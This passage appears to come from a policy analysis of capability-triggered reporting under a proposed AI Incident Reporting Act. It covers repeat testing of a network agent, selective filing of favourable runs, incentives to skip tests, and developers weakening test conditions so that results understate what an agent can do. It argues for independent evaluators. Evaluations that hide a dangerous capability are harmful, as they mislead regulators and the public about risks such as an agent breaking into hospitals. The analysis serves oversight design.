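A repeat test removes most of them. If the developer gives the agent each task ten more times, the chance that it completes at least half of the 400 attempts is about 2.5 per cent. The developer could send a short notice after the first result and the results of the larger test later in a supplementary report, which the AI Incident Reporting Act already provides for.

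Repeat tests can also hide a real danger. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each task will score below 20 about 7 per cent of the time. A developer that ran the test ten times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one such score, and might file only that one. The rule should require developers to count every run.

The authority loses little from a false alarm, because an agent that completes 45 per cent of the tasks is nearly as dangerous as one that completes 50 per cent. But the result is too noisy to show that the agent has improved since April.

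### Whether the rule would reward not testing

A developer that never tests its agent will not learn that the agent has crossed a threshold, so it will have nothing to report, while a competitor that tests carefully may have to report unfavorable results to the government every few months. This objection would be nearly decisive if the law only required developers to report capabilities they knew about.

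If a developer thinks a test has a 20 per cent chance of showing a dangerous capability, and that the resulting delays and repairs would cost $50 million, the test has an expected cost of $10 million. A cynical manager could save that money by cancelling the test. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, but the bill as introduced contains no express duty to test, so the manager would not obviously have violated anything. If the same penalty applied to a missed test, a 30-day delay could cost $60 million. The authority would also notice the missed test, as it would any late periodic report.

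The law can also protect developers that report their results. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a report could not serve as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to prevent a risk to public safety. These provisions might conflict. If the Commerce Department learned from a report that the network agent could break into hospitals and ordered it off the market, the developer and the Department could disagree about whether the order was prohibited regulation or permitted prevention. Congress would need to clarify which it was, because reports are of little use if nobody can act on them.

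Outsiders could do some of the testing. A 2025 bill would have had the Department of Energy run standard evaluations, some of them classified, on the largest models (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them (Quartz, 2026). The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. For the network agent, these requirements would have to apply again after release.

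Legislators might accept a capability trigger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American and international rules up to June 2026 and found that state laws had succeeded when they were modest and mirrored what companies already did. A capability trigger partly fits that description, since developers already set thresholds and test against them. However, California's legislators removed such a trigger from SB 53 in 2025.

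Even if tests were compulsory, a developer that wanted a low score could allow the agent only ten minutes for each task, give it poor instructions, or test a copy with empty notes. It could then accurately report a result that doesn't show what the agent can do. Fixed test conditions would prevent the cruder versions of this, but prompting techniques keep improving, so conditions set now may be out of date within months. An independent evaluator with access to the real product and some freedom to choose how to prompt it would be much harder to fool.
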